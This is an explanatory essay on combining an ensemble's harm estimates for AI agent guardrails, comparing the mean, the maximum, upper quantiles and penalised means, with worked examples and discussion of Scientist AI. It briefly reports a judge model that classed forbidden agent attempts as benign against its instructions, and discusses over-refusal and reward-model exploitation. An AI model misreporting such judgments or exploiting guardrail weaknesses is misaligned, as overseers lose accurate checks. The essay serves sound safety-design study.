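# Maximum, upper quantile or mean: combining an ensemble's harm estimates cautiously

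## Ensembles, harm estimates and the decision to block

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. A guardrail is a check that runs before an action takes effect. The simplest kind estimates the probability that the action will cause some specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold, C. One trained model can supply that estimate, but it can also be badly wrong about a particular case, so a designer may train several models to estimate the same probability. Together these models form an ensemble, and the probability from member i is its harm estimate, h_i. An aggregation rule combines the harm estimates into a single number to compare with C. The mean is the obvious choice, but a designer who worries more about harm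 than about lost work might use the maximum, or an upper quantile such as the second largest estimate.

Suppose an agent that tidies up a company's server proposes to delete a folder of old records. The harm is the loss of data that somebody still needs, and five ensemble members estimate its probability at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40.

| Aggregation rule | Result | Verdict at C = 0.10 | Verdict at C = 0.05 |
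|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.096 | allow | block |
| Second largest | 0.03 | allow | allow |
| Maximum | 0.40 | block | block |

The verdict changes between rows even though the members' answers are the same. The middle row is surprising because it uses the second largest estimate, 0.03, which is less cautious than the mean of 0.096. Four of the five estimates are at or below 0.03, so it is roughly the 80th percentile, which most people would expect to be more cautious than an average. The fifth member alone contributes 0.08 of the mean, but the second largest estimate doesn't depend on how high the top one is. If the fifth member's estimate were 0.99, the mean would rise to 0.214 and the second largest would stay at 0.03. If it were 0.04, the mean would fall to 0.024, below the quantile. Whether an upper quantile is more cautious than the mean therefore depends on how the members disagree,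 and the quantile works worst when only one member gives a high estimate.

The rules rank actions differently, so moving the threshold does not make them equivalent. For example, if all five members estimate 0.15 for a payment, it is riskier than the deletion by the mean (0.15 against 0.096) but less risky by the maximum (0.15 against 0.40). At any value of C, a guardrail that uses the mean therefore blocks the payment whenever it blocks the deletion, and one that uses the maximum blocks the deletion whenever it blocks the payment.

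Published guardrails follow the simple pattern with variations. The guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) takes a possible action and its context and decides whether the action is admissible by comparing estimated harm with a threshold. The system in *DreamGuard* (2026) can pass or block an action, but it can also hold one when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies its threshold to a comparison instead of the raw probability. It withholds an output if harm is sufficiently more likely with the output than with abstention, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm). This comparison makes sense because doing nothing can also be dangerous.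 For example, a 0.096 chance of harm from restarting a hospital's failing monitors looks acceptable if leaving them alone carries a 0.09 chance, but reckless if leaving them alone carries a 0.001 chance.

### Misses and false blocks

A guardrail can let a harmful action through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false block). Over-refusal is a high rate of false blocks. If the folder held the only copy of records that an auditor needs, the mean with C = 0.10 produces a miss. If the folder held junk, the maximum produces a false block. Deciding which rule is better requires counts of misses and false blocks over many actions, because an action with a true harm probability of 0.10 causes no harm nine times out of ten.

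Those counts depend heavily on how rare harm is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested safety classifiers on 6,998 pairs of a user's prompt and a model's response, of which 3.56% were harmful. Given only the prompt, several fine-tuned classifiers reached a precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) of 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of what they blocked was safe. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a ready-made classifier, did much worse without fine-tuning. From the prompt alone, it caught 73% of the harmful pairs at a precision of about 5%, which on this test set means blocking about 3,300 safe pairs to catch about 180 harmful ones. The comparison is a little unfair because its developers trained it for a different definition of harm. But for any classifier, when 96 or 97 cases in 100 are harmless, even a modest error rate on those cases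 can produce far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

All of these are single classifiers. A rule that reacts to the highest of five estimates gives each action five chances to trigger a block, so it misses fewer harmful actions but blocks more harmless ones. How many more it blocks depends on how often the ensemble's members disagree, and why.

### Why the members disagree

Five copies of one model would return identical estimates, so the members of an ensemble need to differ. The method that takes the fewest resources is to vary the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Designers can also give each member a different sample of the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits an ensemble's disagreement into a part that comes from the data and a part that comes from randomness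 in training. With more resources, designers can pretrain each member separately, starting from scratch on raw text, or use models from different developers.

Two models trained from different seeds can learn from the same examples, score equally well on the same test, and still differ about the folder, because the examples do not determine a unique answer. Suppose that every folder in the training data with "old" in its name was also one that no program used. One model may learn that deleting folders with such names is harmless, and another that deleting unused folders is harmless. Both rules fit the data perfectly, but they give different results for a folder named "old" that the billing program reads every night.

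D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point, so by that measure the classifiers were interchangeable. They then tested the classifiers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on average 50.9% of the time on ObjectNet, compared with 24.5% on ordinary test images of the same types of object. For a larger model with far more pretraining, the rates were 25.3% and 9.4%, which suggests that scale reduces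 the problem without removing it.

Those figures concern labels, but a guardrail uses probabilities, which can differ between models in the same way. In another of the team's experiments, ten models screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Two of them, identical except for the seed, had nearly the same calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in that data. This is a problem for a guardrail because the actions that most need a check are often the ones least like the training data.

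Newer evidence points the same way, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical image classifiers in groups of 50, varying only the initial weights of the last layer within each group. In their main comparison, only two models were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group. Yet the share of cases on which models in a group disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one model type on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The disagreement clustered on particular images, which makes it more useful as a warning sign, but there were also images that every model in a group got wrong.

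*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these studies to a harm check. The researchers fine-tuned language models to detect toxic text and found that the decision on about 30% of texts could change with the random seed. Human annotators agreed unanimously on some of the texts that split the models, so disagreement within an ensemble does not always mean that a case is hard.

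*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found training largely consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This is weaker counterevidence than it seems, because the 50 image classifiers were also broadly consistent and still differed on individual pictures.

Ensemble members from different developers vary more, but some of that variation is less useful. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a panel of models from several companies judged how safely AI agents had behaved. Individual judges matched the reference labels between 63.0% and 74.1% of the time. The panel's verdict was right in 97.7% of cases when it was unanimous. When there was only a majority, the best single judge was right in 60.7% of cases and the worst in 44.3%, so disagreement was an excellent sign that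 a verdict might be wrong. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) shows that disagreement can also have other causes. Three judge models assessed the same agent runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was systematically more lenient than the judge chosen for the benchmark. It often classed failed attempts at forbidden actions as benign, although the instructions required it to count them as dangerous. This disagreement had little to do with how risky the actions were, because one judge was in effect using a different criterion, and neither averaging the estimates nor taking the maximum can correct for that.

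### Chance and ignorance

If five models estimate the probability that a fair coin lands heads, all five should give 0.5. They are as uncertain as possible about the toss, but they agree. This uncertainty comes from chance in the world and is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about which model of the world is right, is the kind that shows up as disagreement. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) states the standard view that the epistemic term is large when ensemble members disagree, vanishes when they agree, and in principle shrinks with more data.

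For a yes-or-no event such as harm, the split is short enough to do by hand. Write m for the mean of the estimates. The law of total variance, which *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) uses for this purpose, then gives:

m(1 − m) = average of h_i(1 − h_i) + variance of the h_i

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the members' estimate of the randomness in the outcome itself, and the last term is their disagreement. For the folder, this gives 0.087 = 0.064 + 0.023, so about 27% of the uncertainty is disagreement. A second version replaces variance with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the epistemic part, which reflects disagreement, as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.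 For the folder, that is 0.456 − 0.306 = 0.150 bits, or 33% of the total. The two measures can give different shares, and there is no deep reason to prefer one for this purpose.

If all five members had given 0.096, the mean and the total uncertainty would be unchanged, but the epistemic part would be zero. The maximum, the second largest and the mean would all be 0.096, so all three rules would allow the deletion at C = 0.10 and block it at C = 0.05. The choice of rule therefore matters only where members disagree, and it is a choice about how to treat ignorance. When a split ensemble and a unanimous one have the same average, the mean rule treats them alike, while the maximum rule treats the split one as more dangerous.

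When the ensemble's members agree, the measured epistemic term vanishes, but they may all lack the same information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* also acknowledges that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is often blurred. For example, a model given only the folder's name has to treat whether some program will open it tonight as chance, but a model with access to the server's schedule could check.

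### Weighing rival theories

So far every member has counted equally, which is reasonable only if each is equally likely to be right. Bayes' rule is the standard way to improve on this. We give each rival theory a weight before seeing the data (its prior), then multiply that weight by the probability of the observed data under that theory (its likelihood). Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the theories' posterior weights, or the posterior for short.

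We can treat the five members as five theories with equal priors. If all of them explain the past data equally well, each has a posterior weight of one fifth, and the weighted average of their predictions is 0.096, as before. If the fifth theory gave the data only half the probability that each of the others did, its weight would fall to one ninth, the others would rise to two ninths each, and the average would drop to 0.062, which would still block the deletion at C = 0.05. Ordinary training does not produce weights like these, and it may hide the disagreement between theories altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that when two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the usual training methods let a model settle on either, arbitrarily and with full confidence.

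Even correct weights don't settle which rule to use. Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, a mistaken majority can outweigh a correct member who predicts harm. If it adopts the highest prediction, it can be sure that the true probability of harm is no higher. For the folder, this gives an upper limit of 0.40, provided that one of the five members is right.

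## Averaging the members' estimates

Averaging the committee's predictions has a better justification than convenience. If the posterior weights on the rival theories are sound, the weighted average of their predictions is the probability of harm given everything known so far. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. For an action a and data D, it is:

P(harm | a, D) = sum over theories T of P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

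Here P(T | D) is the posterior weight of theory T, and P(harm | a, T) is the probability of harm if T is true.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly for neural networks, because it has a term for every possible setting of their parameters. The usual workaround is to draw M theories at random in proportion to their posterior weights, so that a theory with weight 0.3 comes up in about 30% of draws, and take the plain average of their predictions. Likelier theories already come up more often, so the average needs no further weighting. The ensemble mean, (h_1 + … + h_M)/M, has the same form. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior that gives each trained network a weight of 1/M and every other network a weight of zero. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a more general formula in which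 each model can have its own weight.

The approximation works if the members behave like random draws from a sound posterior, but ordinary training does not produce them. Each training run climbs to a peak of the posterior and stops there, so the members are a collection of peaks, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) points out. (Ensembles can give true draws for linear models, but not for standard neural networks.) *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists three problems: several runs may reach the same peak, the peaks may have very different posterior probabilities, and training discards competing models near a peak in favour of one that fits slightly better. If one peak holds 90% of the posterior and another 10%, but training runs reach each equally often, the mean gives the second peak five times its correct weight.

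Some researchers think this worry is overdone. Wilson and Izmailov argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that ensembles can approximate the posterior predictive better than some explicitly Bayesian methods, because those methods explore a single region full of near-duplicate models while an ensemble covers several regions. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that an accurate average does not even require samples from the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links ensembles to empirical Bayes, a method in which the data also determine the prior. These are good reasons to expect accurate predictions on typical cases, but they are less reassuring for a guardrail, which may depend on a theory that fits the data slightly worse than its rivals and predicts a rare harm.

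Even an ensemble drawn exactly from the posterior can miss a low-weight theory that predicts harm. Suppose that a theory with a posterior weight of 0.05 gives an action a harm probability of 1, and all the others give 0. The posterior predictive probability of harm is then 0.05. Five random draws miss the theory 77% of the time, giving a mean of 0, and otherwise give a mean of at least 0.20. These errors cancel out over many ensembles, but a designer usually trains only one. With 50 members, the chance of missing the theory falls to about 8%. Using the maximum instead of the mean does not help, because the maximum is also 0 if no member represents the theory.

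### Setting the threshold from costs

Once we have the mean, m, we need to choose C, the threshold above which the guardrail blocks an action. Let B be the benefit of acting and L the loss if the harm happens. If the benefit arrives whether or not the harm happens, acting is worth B − mL on average and blocking is worth nothing. The guardrail should therefore block when mL is greater than B, which gives C = B/L.

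This follows the general rule in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) of choosing the decision with the lowest expected loss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses a slightly different threshold, proposed by the computer scientist Charles Elkan, which divides the loss from a false block by the sum of the losses from a false block and a miss. In our terms this is B/(B + L), which is correct if there is no benefit when the harm occurs. The two thresholds are almost equal when L is much larger than B.

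In the earlier example of the folder of old records, the five estimates had a mean of 0.096. If deleting the folder saves $50 in storage and reconstructing the records would cost $5,000 if somebody needed them, then C = 0.01 (or 0.0099 by Elkan's formula). The expected loss is $480 against a benefit of $50, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. It would do so even without the fifth member's high estimate, because the other four estimates average 0.02, for an expected loss of $100.

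A mean can be very cautious when the harm is severe. The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.05 in the earlier table are right only if the loss is 10 or 20 times the benefit, respectively, and many harms people build guardrails against are far worse than that. A low C makes the threshold cautious without changing the estimate, though decision theorists disagree about whether caution belongs in the threshold.

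A single value of C is often too crude, because deleting a scratch file and deleting a payroll database have different losses. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can have its own threshold. There can also be an option between allowing and blocking, such as asking a person. Suppose a person can check the folder for $5 and is always right. With the same benefit and loss as before, and no benefit if the person blocks the deletion, the best choice is to allow the deletion when the probability of harm is below about 0.001, ask the person when it is between 0.001 and 0.90, and block the deletion when it is higher. At 0.096, the best choice is to ask.

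The weak point is calibration. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that a threshold computed from costs is optimal only if the probabilities are calibrated for those costs. With C = 0.0001, the models must distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, and checking whether they can takes tens of thousands of labelled cases. A designer can instead try many thresholds on a validation set and keep the one with the lowest total cost. But the set may contain no examples of a severe, rare harm, in which case the threshold with the lowest total cost is the one that never blocks anything.

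### Dilution

Suppose one member of an ensemble of M gives a harm probability of p and all the others give 0. The mean is then p/M. With p = 0.9, that is 0.18 for five members, 0.045 for 20 and 0.009 for 100. Adding members that give 0 therefore makes the guardrail less likely to block.

Dilution has a limit, however. The mean can never be less than the largest estimate divided by M, so the guardrail always blocks if any member's estimate exceeds M × C. For an action with a benefit of $50, this gives:

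| Loss from harm | C | Lone estimate needed to block, 5 members | Lone estimate needed to block, 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.10 | above 0.50 | impossible |
| $5,000 | 0.01 | above 0.05 | above 0.20 |
| $500,000 | 0.0001 | above 0.0005 | above 0.002 |

In the bottom row, one member with an estimate of 1 in 400 can block the action even if the other 19 estimate no risk. In the top row, a lone member cannot block it even with an estimate of 1. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem when the harm is moderate, the ensemble is large, or the designer chooses C by habit instead of calculating it from the costs.

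Whether dilution is a mistake depends on how often the lone member is right. In the top row with 20 members, if one member gives 0.9 and the rest give 0, the mean is 0.045, so the guardrail would allow all of 1,000 such actions. If the lone member is right one time in 20, about 45 of the actions cause harm. The losses come to $22,500 and the benefits to $50,000, so allowing the actions was correct, and blocking them would have meant about 955 false blocks. If the lone member is right every time, the estimates, the mean and the verdicts are the same, but 900 actions cause harm and the losses come to $450,000.

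The second case goes wrong because the lone member gets the same weight as the others, 1/M. If it deserves a weight of w, the estimate should be w × p, and the guardrail should block the action when w is greater than C/p, which here is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. An 11% chance that the lone member is right is therefore enough to block the action, even if it is probably wrong. The member would deserve more weight if, for example, it had learned from data that the others lacked, such as records of which programs open which folders.

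When people can recover from a harm, evidence can correct the weights quickly. Suppose the lone member starts with a weight of 1/20 and puts the probability of harm at 0.9, while the others put it at 0.01. After one such action causes harm, Bayes' rule raises the lone member's weight to 0.83, and the ensemble's estimate for the next similar action rises to about 0.75. A fixed ensemble with equal weights makes this correction only if someone retrains or reweights it. If the first harm is irreversible, the correction comes too late, which is the best argument for a rule that follows the most cautious plausible theory and accepts the extra false blocks.

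### Averaging over theories in Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating the posterior predictive, which averages the theories' predictions. Averaging avoids relying on a single explanation, as ordinary training can. If two explanations are equally good and only one predicts harm, the average still includes half of that explanation's harm estimate. This makes the mean more cautious than a single overconfident model.

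The inference machine learns to output the average directly, so readers cannot tell from a single answer of 0.096 whether the theories agreed. The prior can also dilute a high harm estimate. Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues use that figure to argue that theories with hidden agendas would have little influence. But the same arithmetic applies to a theory that is longer because the hazard it describes is complicated. If such a theory is ten bits longer than a rival that predicts no harm, and fits the data no better, even a harm probability of 1 adds only about 0.001 to the average. That is correct if simpler theories are that much more likely to be true, but otherwise the average could dangerously understate the risk.

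A theory that the world model never finds contributes nothing to the harm estimate. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accept that no feasible amount of computing guarantees success. They suggest giving the system all existing human scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least considers those. They also propose putting confidence intervals around the harm estimate and using a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain.

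The proposed guardrail averages over theories of how the world works, but it is closer to a maximum (or even stricter) over what the safety rules mean. Because the rules are ambiguous, it estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of them. Suppose a rule has three equally plausible interpretations, and an action has a 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10 chance of violating them. The average is 0.05, but the chance of violating at least one is between 0.10 and 0.15, depending on how much the violations overlap. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a more lenient rule, which estimates the expected probability of harm across interpretations.

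### One predictor with a margin

The 2026 version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (June, revised in July), relies on one predictor that training pushes towards the posterior. At run time, however, a helper model called the Explainer can propose several sets of relevant statements, and the system then averages the predictor's answers over them. If only one set in 20 includes a statement about the hazard, averaging dilutes that set's effect on the estimate, as it does with a single member of an ensemble.

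Bengio and colleagues (2026) instead add caution first by lowering the guardrail's blocking threshold to allow for approximation error. If the predictor's estimate is very likely to be within 0.01 of the posterior's, a guardrail meant to keep the posterior's harm probability below 0.05 should block anything above 0.04. More computing power reduces the error, so the margin can shrink too. The margin protects against differences between the predictor and the posterior, but not against errors in the posterior itself. If averaging in the posterior dilutes a correct theory's harm estimate, a perfect predictor reproduces the diluted estimate, and the margin for approximation error is zero. The margin is also hard to use with very low thresholds, because a guardrail with a threshold of C = 0.0001 and a possible error of 0.01 would have to block everything.

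They then apply the log-odds limit described earlier. For the hospital monitors, restarting raises the log-odds of harm by 0.07 when leaving them alone is nearly as risky, and by 4.66 when leaving them alone is almost safe. A limit of 0.69, which allows the odds to double, would permit the first restart and block the second. This limit is not equivalent to a threshold derived from costs, because the same increase in log-odds can add very different amounts to the expected loss. Doubling the odds raises a risk of 0.001 to 0.002 and a risk of 0.20 to 0.33. If the harm would cause a $5,000 loss, the first increase adds about $5 to the expected loss and the second about $667. Bengio and colleagues also assume that abstaining is the safe default, and they note that the threshold needs separate analysis when abstaining is not safe, as with the monitors.

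Small rises can also add up. If 20 outputs each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects add, the odds grow more than sevenfold, although no single output came near the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a risk budget that the system uses up over many outputs, but they leave its design to future work. Their guardrail also has no term for the benefit of acting. *AI Safety* (2026), a later description of the approach, has the predictor estimate likely benefits as well as harms and uncertainty before a consequential action, which is closer to the cost-based rule.

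### Epistemic caution and its exceptions

Bengio and colleagues also define epistemic caution, which concerns false confidence. For a small number ρ, say 0.10, the predictor fails on a question if its answer is below 0.05 (half of ρ) while the posterior's is above 0.10, or if its answer is above 0.95 while the posterior's is below 0.90. Training is epistemically cautious if, for every choice of ρ, the share of deployment questions with such failures shrinks towards zero as training continues. False confidence that an action is harmful counts as a failure just as much as false confidence that it is safe, so epistemic caution differs from erring towards higher harm estimates.

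Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that training makes gaps of any fixed size increasingly rare on the questions that come up in deployment, so failures become rare too. The proof therefore depends mostly on this assumption, which nobody has yet tested on a full system of this kind.

After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some unusual questions. Bengio and colleagues compare these to the untested conditions in which an established scientific theory turns out to be wrong. Even rare failures can matter, since a guardrail that checks a million actions a day with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail ten times a day. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about this research programme, Bengio made the stronger claim that we can trust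 such a system when it expresses high confidence, according to the talk's published summary. The 2026 paper supports this claim for most questions, but not all.

Its main safety theorem bounds only the chance that training produces a predictor whose errors add up to serious harm. The argument is that such errors must form a coordinated pattern, which training does not reward. In one illustration, a chatbot's guardrail would have to make 100 wrong judgments for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and they were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000, though the theorem itself does not assume independence. Deleting an irreplaceable folder takes only one wrong judgment, which has a 1 in 100 chance in the same illustration.

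Bengio and colleagues exclude uncoordinated honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions designed to fool the predictor, and the safety of agents built on top of it. Their theorems also leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from the nonprofit behind the research, gives similar limits and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also promotes the system as a guardrail for other companies' most advanced AI. The exclusion of honest mistakes is a serious gap for that use, because a guardrail that averages the estimates of several theories can let a harmful action through when most of those theories are wrong, even if it has no hidden goal.

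## Taking the maximum, an upper quantile or a penalised mean

If most of an ensemble's theories underestimate an action's harm, a correct high estimate can still block the action, but only if the aggregation rule gives high estimates more influence than an average does. The maximum uses only the highest estimate. An upper quantile or a penalised mean gives that estimate less influence, which makes a faulty member less likely to block a safe action but a real harm more likely to be missed.

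### The maximum

The rule is max(h_1, …, h_M), which gives 0.40 for the folder of old records. As with the committee of wise people, this is an upper bound on the true probability of harm if at least one member is right, or just doesn't underestimate it, because the maximum is never below that member's estimate. In that case, a guardrail that uses the maximum blocks every action whose true probability of harm is above C.

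This condition is fairly weak because no member has to be exactly right, and different members can satisfy it for different actions. If one member has learned about databases and another about payments, the maximum would protect against both kinds of harm.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, make the same argument about reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. High scores are good, so the pessimistic choice is the lowest score in the ensemble. That score is not inflated as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, so the language model cannot exploit the other members' errors. They point out that the mean lacks this protection, because one inflated score raises it even when the other members are accurate.

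The guarantee covers missed harms but not false alarms. A member that returns 1 for every action meets the condition, yet it makes the guardrail block everything. A smaller fault can also block harmless actions. If one member gives 0.60 to every command that contains the word "delete", the agent cannot delete even a scratch file at C = 0.10, whatever the other estimates are. Adding accurate members does not help, because a new member can raise the maximum but never lower it.

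### How the maximum grows with the ensemble

Suppose that the members' estimates for some action scatter normally and independently around a common average, with standard deviation σ. The more members there are, the higher the highest estimate tends to be. There is no simple exact formula for its expected value, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values. The maximum is on average 1.16σ above the common average for 5 members, 1.54σ for 10, 1.87σ for 20 and 2.51σ for 100. A simple upper bound, σ√(2 log M), shows that the growth slows down but never stops. (It is a poor estimate for small ensembles, giving 1.79σ for 5 members.)

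For example, suppose the common average is 0.05 and σ is 0.03. The expected maximum is 0.085 with 5 members, 0.096 with 10 and 0.125 with 100. At C = 0.10, the chance that at least one member's estimate is high enough to block the action rises from 22% to 39% to over 99%. The guardrail becomes much stricter even though nobody has learned anything new about the action. A designer who adds members to get better estimates therefore also needs to reset C.

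*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a fixed set of recorded experience. The ensemble members estimate future reward, so the pessimistic choice is the minimum. The paper shows that the expected minimum of normally distributed estimates is roughly the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that the multiple grows with the number of members. Its approximation gives multiples of 1.19 for 5 members and 2.51 for 100, close to the computed values. The size of the ensemble therefore implicitly sets the penalty on disagreement.

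Real ensembles differ from this model in two ways. First, members that learned from the same data share some of their errors, which slows the growth. If every pair of members has a correlation of ρ, the multiples are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves them. But the shared error stays in the maximum however many members there are. Second, estimates of small probabilities are rarely normally distributed. They tend to cluster near zero with an occasional high value, as they do for the folder, whose maximum is 2.00 standard deviations above the mean instead of the expected 1.16.

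### A quantile is a vote

An upper quantile leaves out the highest estimates so that one member's faulty high estimate can't determine the result. The simplest version sorts the estimates and takes the k-th largest, so k = 1 is the maximum and k = 2 gives 0.03 for the folder.

The k-th largest estimate exceeds C exactly when at least k members' estimates do. If the k-th largest exceeds C, so do the k − 1 estimates ranked above it. If it is C or less, only those k − 1 estimates can exceed C. The quantile rule is therefore a k-of-M vote, in which each estimate above C counts as a vote to block. For the folder, there is one vote to block at C = 0.10, two at C = 0.025 and four at C = 0.015.

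A vote uses only whether each estimate is above C. This is convenient when members come from different developers and their probabilities are not comparable, because each member can have its own threshold. But it ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold. If four members give 0.09 and the fifth gives 0.99, only one votes to block at C = 0.10, so a 2-of-5 rule allows the action even though the mean is 0.27.

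Many statistics packages interpolate between neighbouring values when they compute a quantile. By the usual method, the 80th percentile for the folder is 0.104, a fifth of the way from 0.03 to 0.40. That is enough to block at C = 0.10, even though only one estimate exceeds 0.10. A designer who wants the quantile to work as a vote should sort the estimates and use the one at the chosen rank.

The guarantee becomes more demanding as k rises. The k-th largest estimate is at least the true probability p if at least k members do not underestimate it, and at most p if fewer than k members overestimate it. With k = 2, a member that returns 1 for every action cannot block everything alone. But it always supplies one of the two votes needed to block an action, so any one of the other four members can supply the second.

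Requiring two votes instead of one can make the ensemble much more tolerant of faulty members. If each of five members wrongly exceeds C on 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the change cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from about 23% to 2%. But the rule also ignores a lone member that is correct. If only the fifth member has learned that the billing program reads the old folder, its high estimate will not block the action.

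A designer who enlarges the ensemble must also decide whether k stays fixed or grows with it. If k stays at 2, the guardrail becomes stricter as members are added. Under the normal model, the second largest estimate is on average 0.50σ above the common average for 5 members, 1.00σ for 10 and 1.41σ for 20. If k is always a fifth of the ensemble, the figures are 1.16σ, 1.00σ and 0.92σ, and they approach 0.84σ as the ensemble grows, so adding members no longer makes the guardrail stricter. However, an ensemble of 100 then blocks a harmful action only if at least 20 members' estimates are above the threshold, so correct high estimates from only a few members are not enough to block it.

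### Penalising disagreement

Another approach is to add a penalty to the mean when the members disagree. The penalised mean is m + λs, where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation of the estimates and λ is a number the designer chooses. For the folder, s is 0.152, so λ = 1 gives about 0.248.

This calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by M. Dividing by M − 1 instead gives 0.170 and raises the result to 0.266, which would change the verdict at C = 0.25. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use the population version. They subtract it because their ensemble members estimate rewards rather than harm. They interpret this standard deviation as an estimate of the posterior's spread. In a simplified linear setting, they show that a suitable multiple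 of it estimates the penalty in a standard lower confidence bound, a deliberately low figure that the true value is unlikely to fall below.

The penalised mean makes the degree of caution explicit through λ. Under the normal model, adding members improves the estimate of s without steadily raising the result, whereas the maximum keeps rising. A lone high estimate still loses influence as the ensemble grows, though more slowly than under the mean. If one member gives H and the rest give 0, the mean is H/M, while the penalised mean with λ = 1 is H(1 + √(M − 1))/M. With 20 members, the mean is 0.05H and the penalised mean is 0.27H.

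To give the same guarantee as the maximum, λ must be at least √(M − 1), because the highest of M estimates can be up to √(M − 1) standard deviations above the mean. Let d be the distance from the mean to the highest estimate. The deviations of the other M − 1 members must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(M − 1). Adding d² for the highest member and dividing by M gives a variance of at least d²/(M − 1), so d is at most √(M − 1) standard deviations. With five members, λ = 2 is always enough, and for the folder it gives 0.400, almost exactly the maximum. With 100 members, λ has to be 9.95, which would make the guardrail far too strict in most cases.

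A more serious defect of the penalised mean is that a higher estimate can lower the result. Suppose four members give an action 0.10 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so λ = 1 gives 0.12. If all five members give a second action 0.10, the standard deviation is 0 and the result is 0.10. At C = 0.11, the guardrail blocks the first action and allows the second, although no member gives the second a lower estimate. With five members, this can happen whenever λ is above 0.5, but λ must be at least 2 to match the maximum's guarantee. In an ensemble of more than two members, no λ both provides that guarantee and avoids this defect.

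Coste and colleagues penalise the variance instead of the standard deviation. In terms of harm, their rule is m + λs², which gives 0.119 for the folder with λ = 1. Variances of probabilities are small, so minor disagreements barely change the result. With the same λ, a standard deviation of 0.02 adds 0.02 under the standard-deviation penalty but only 0.0004 under the variance penalty. A designer needs a much larger λ to get a similar effect, and raising a low estimate can still lower the result.

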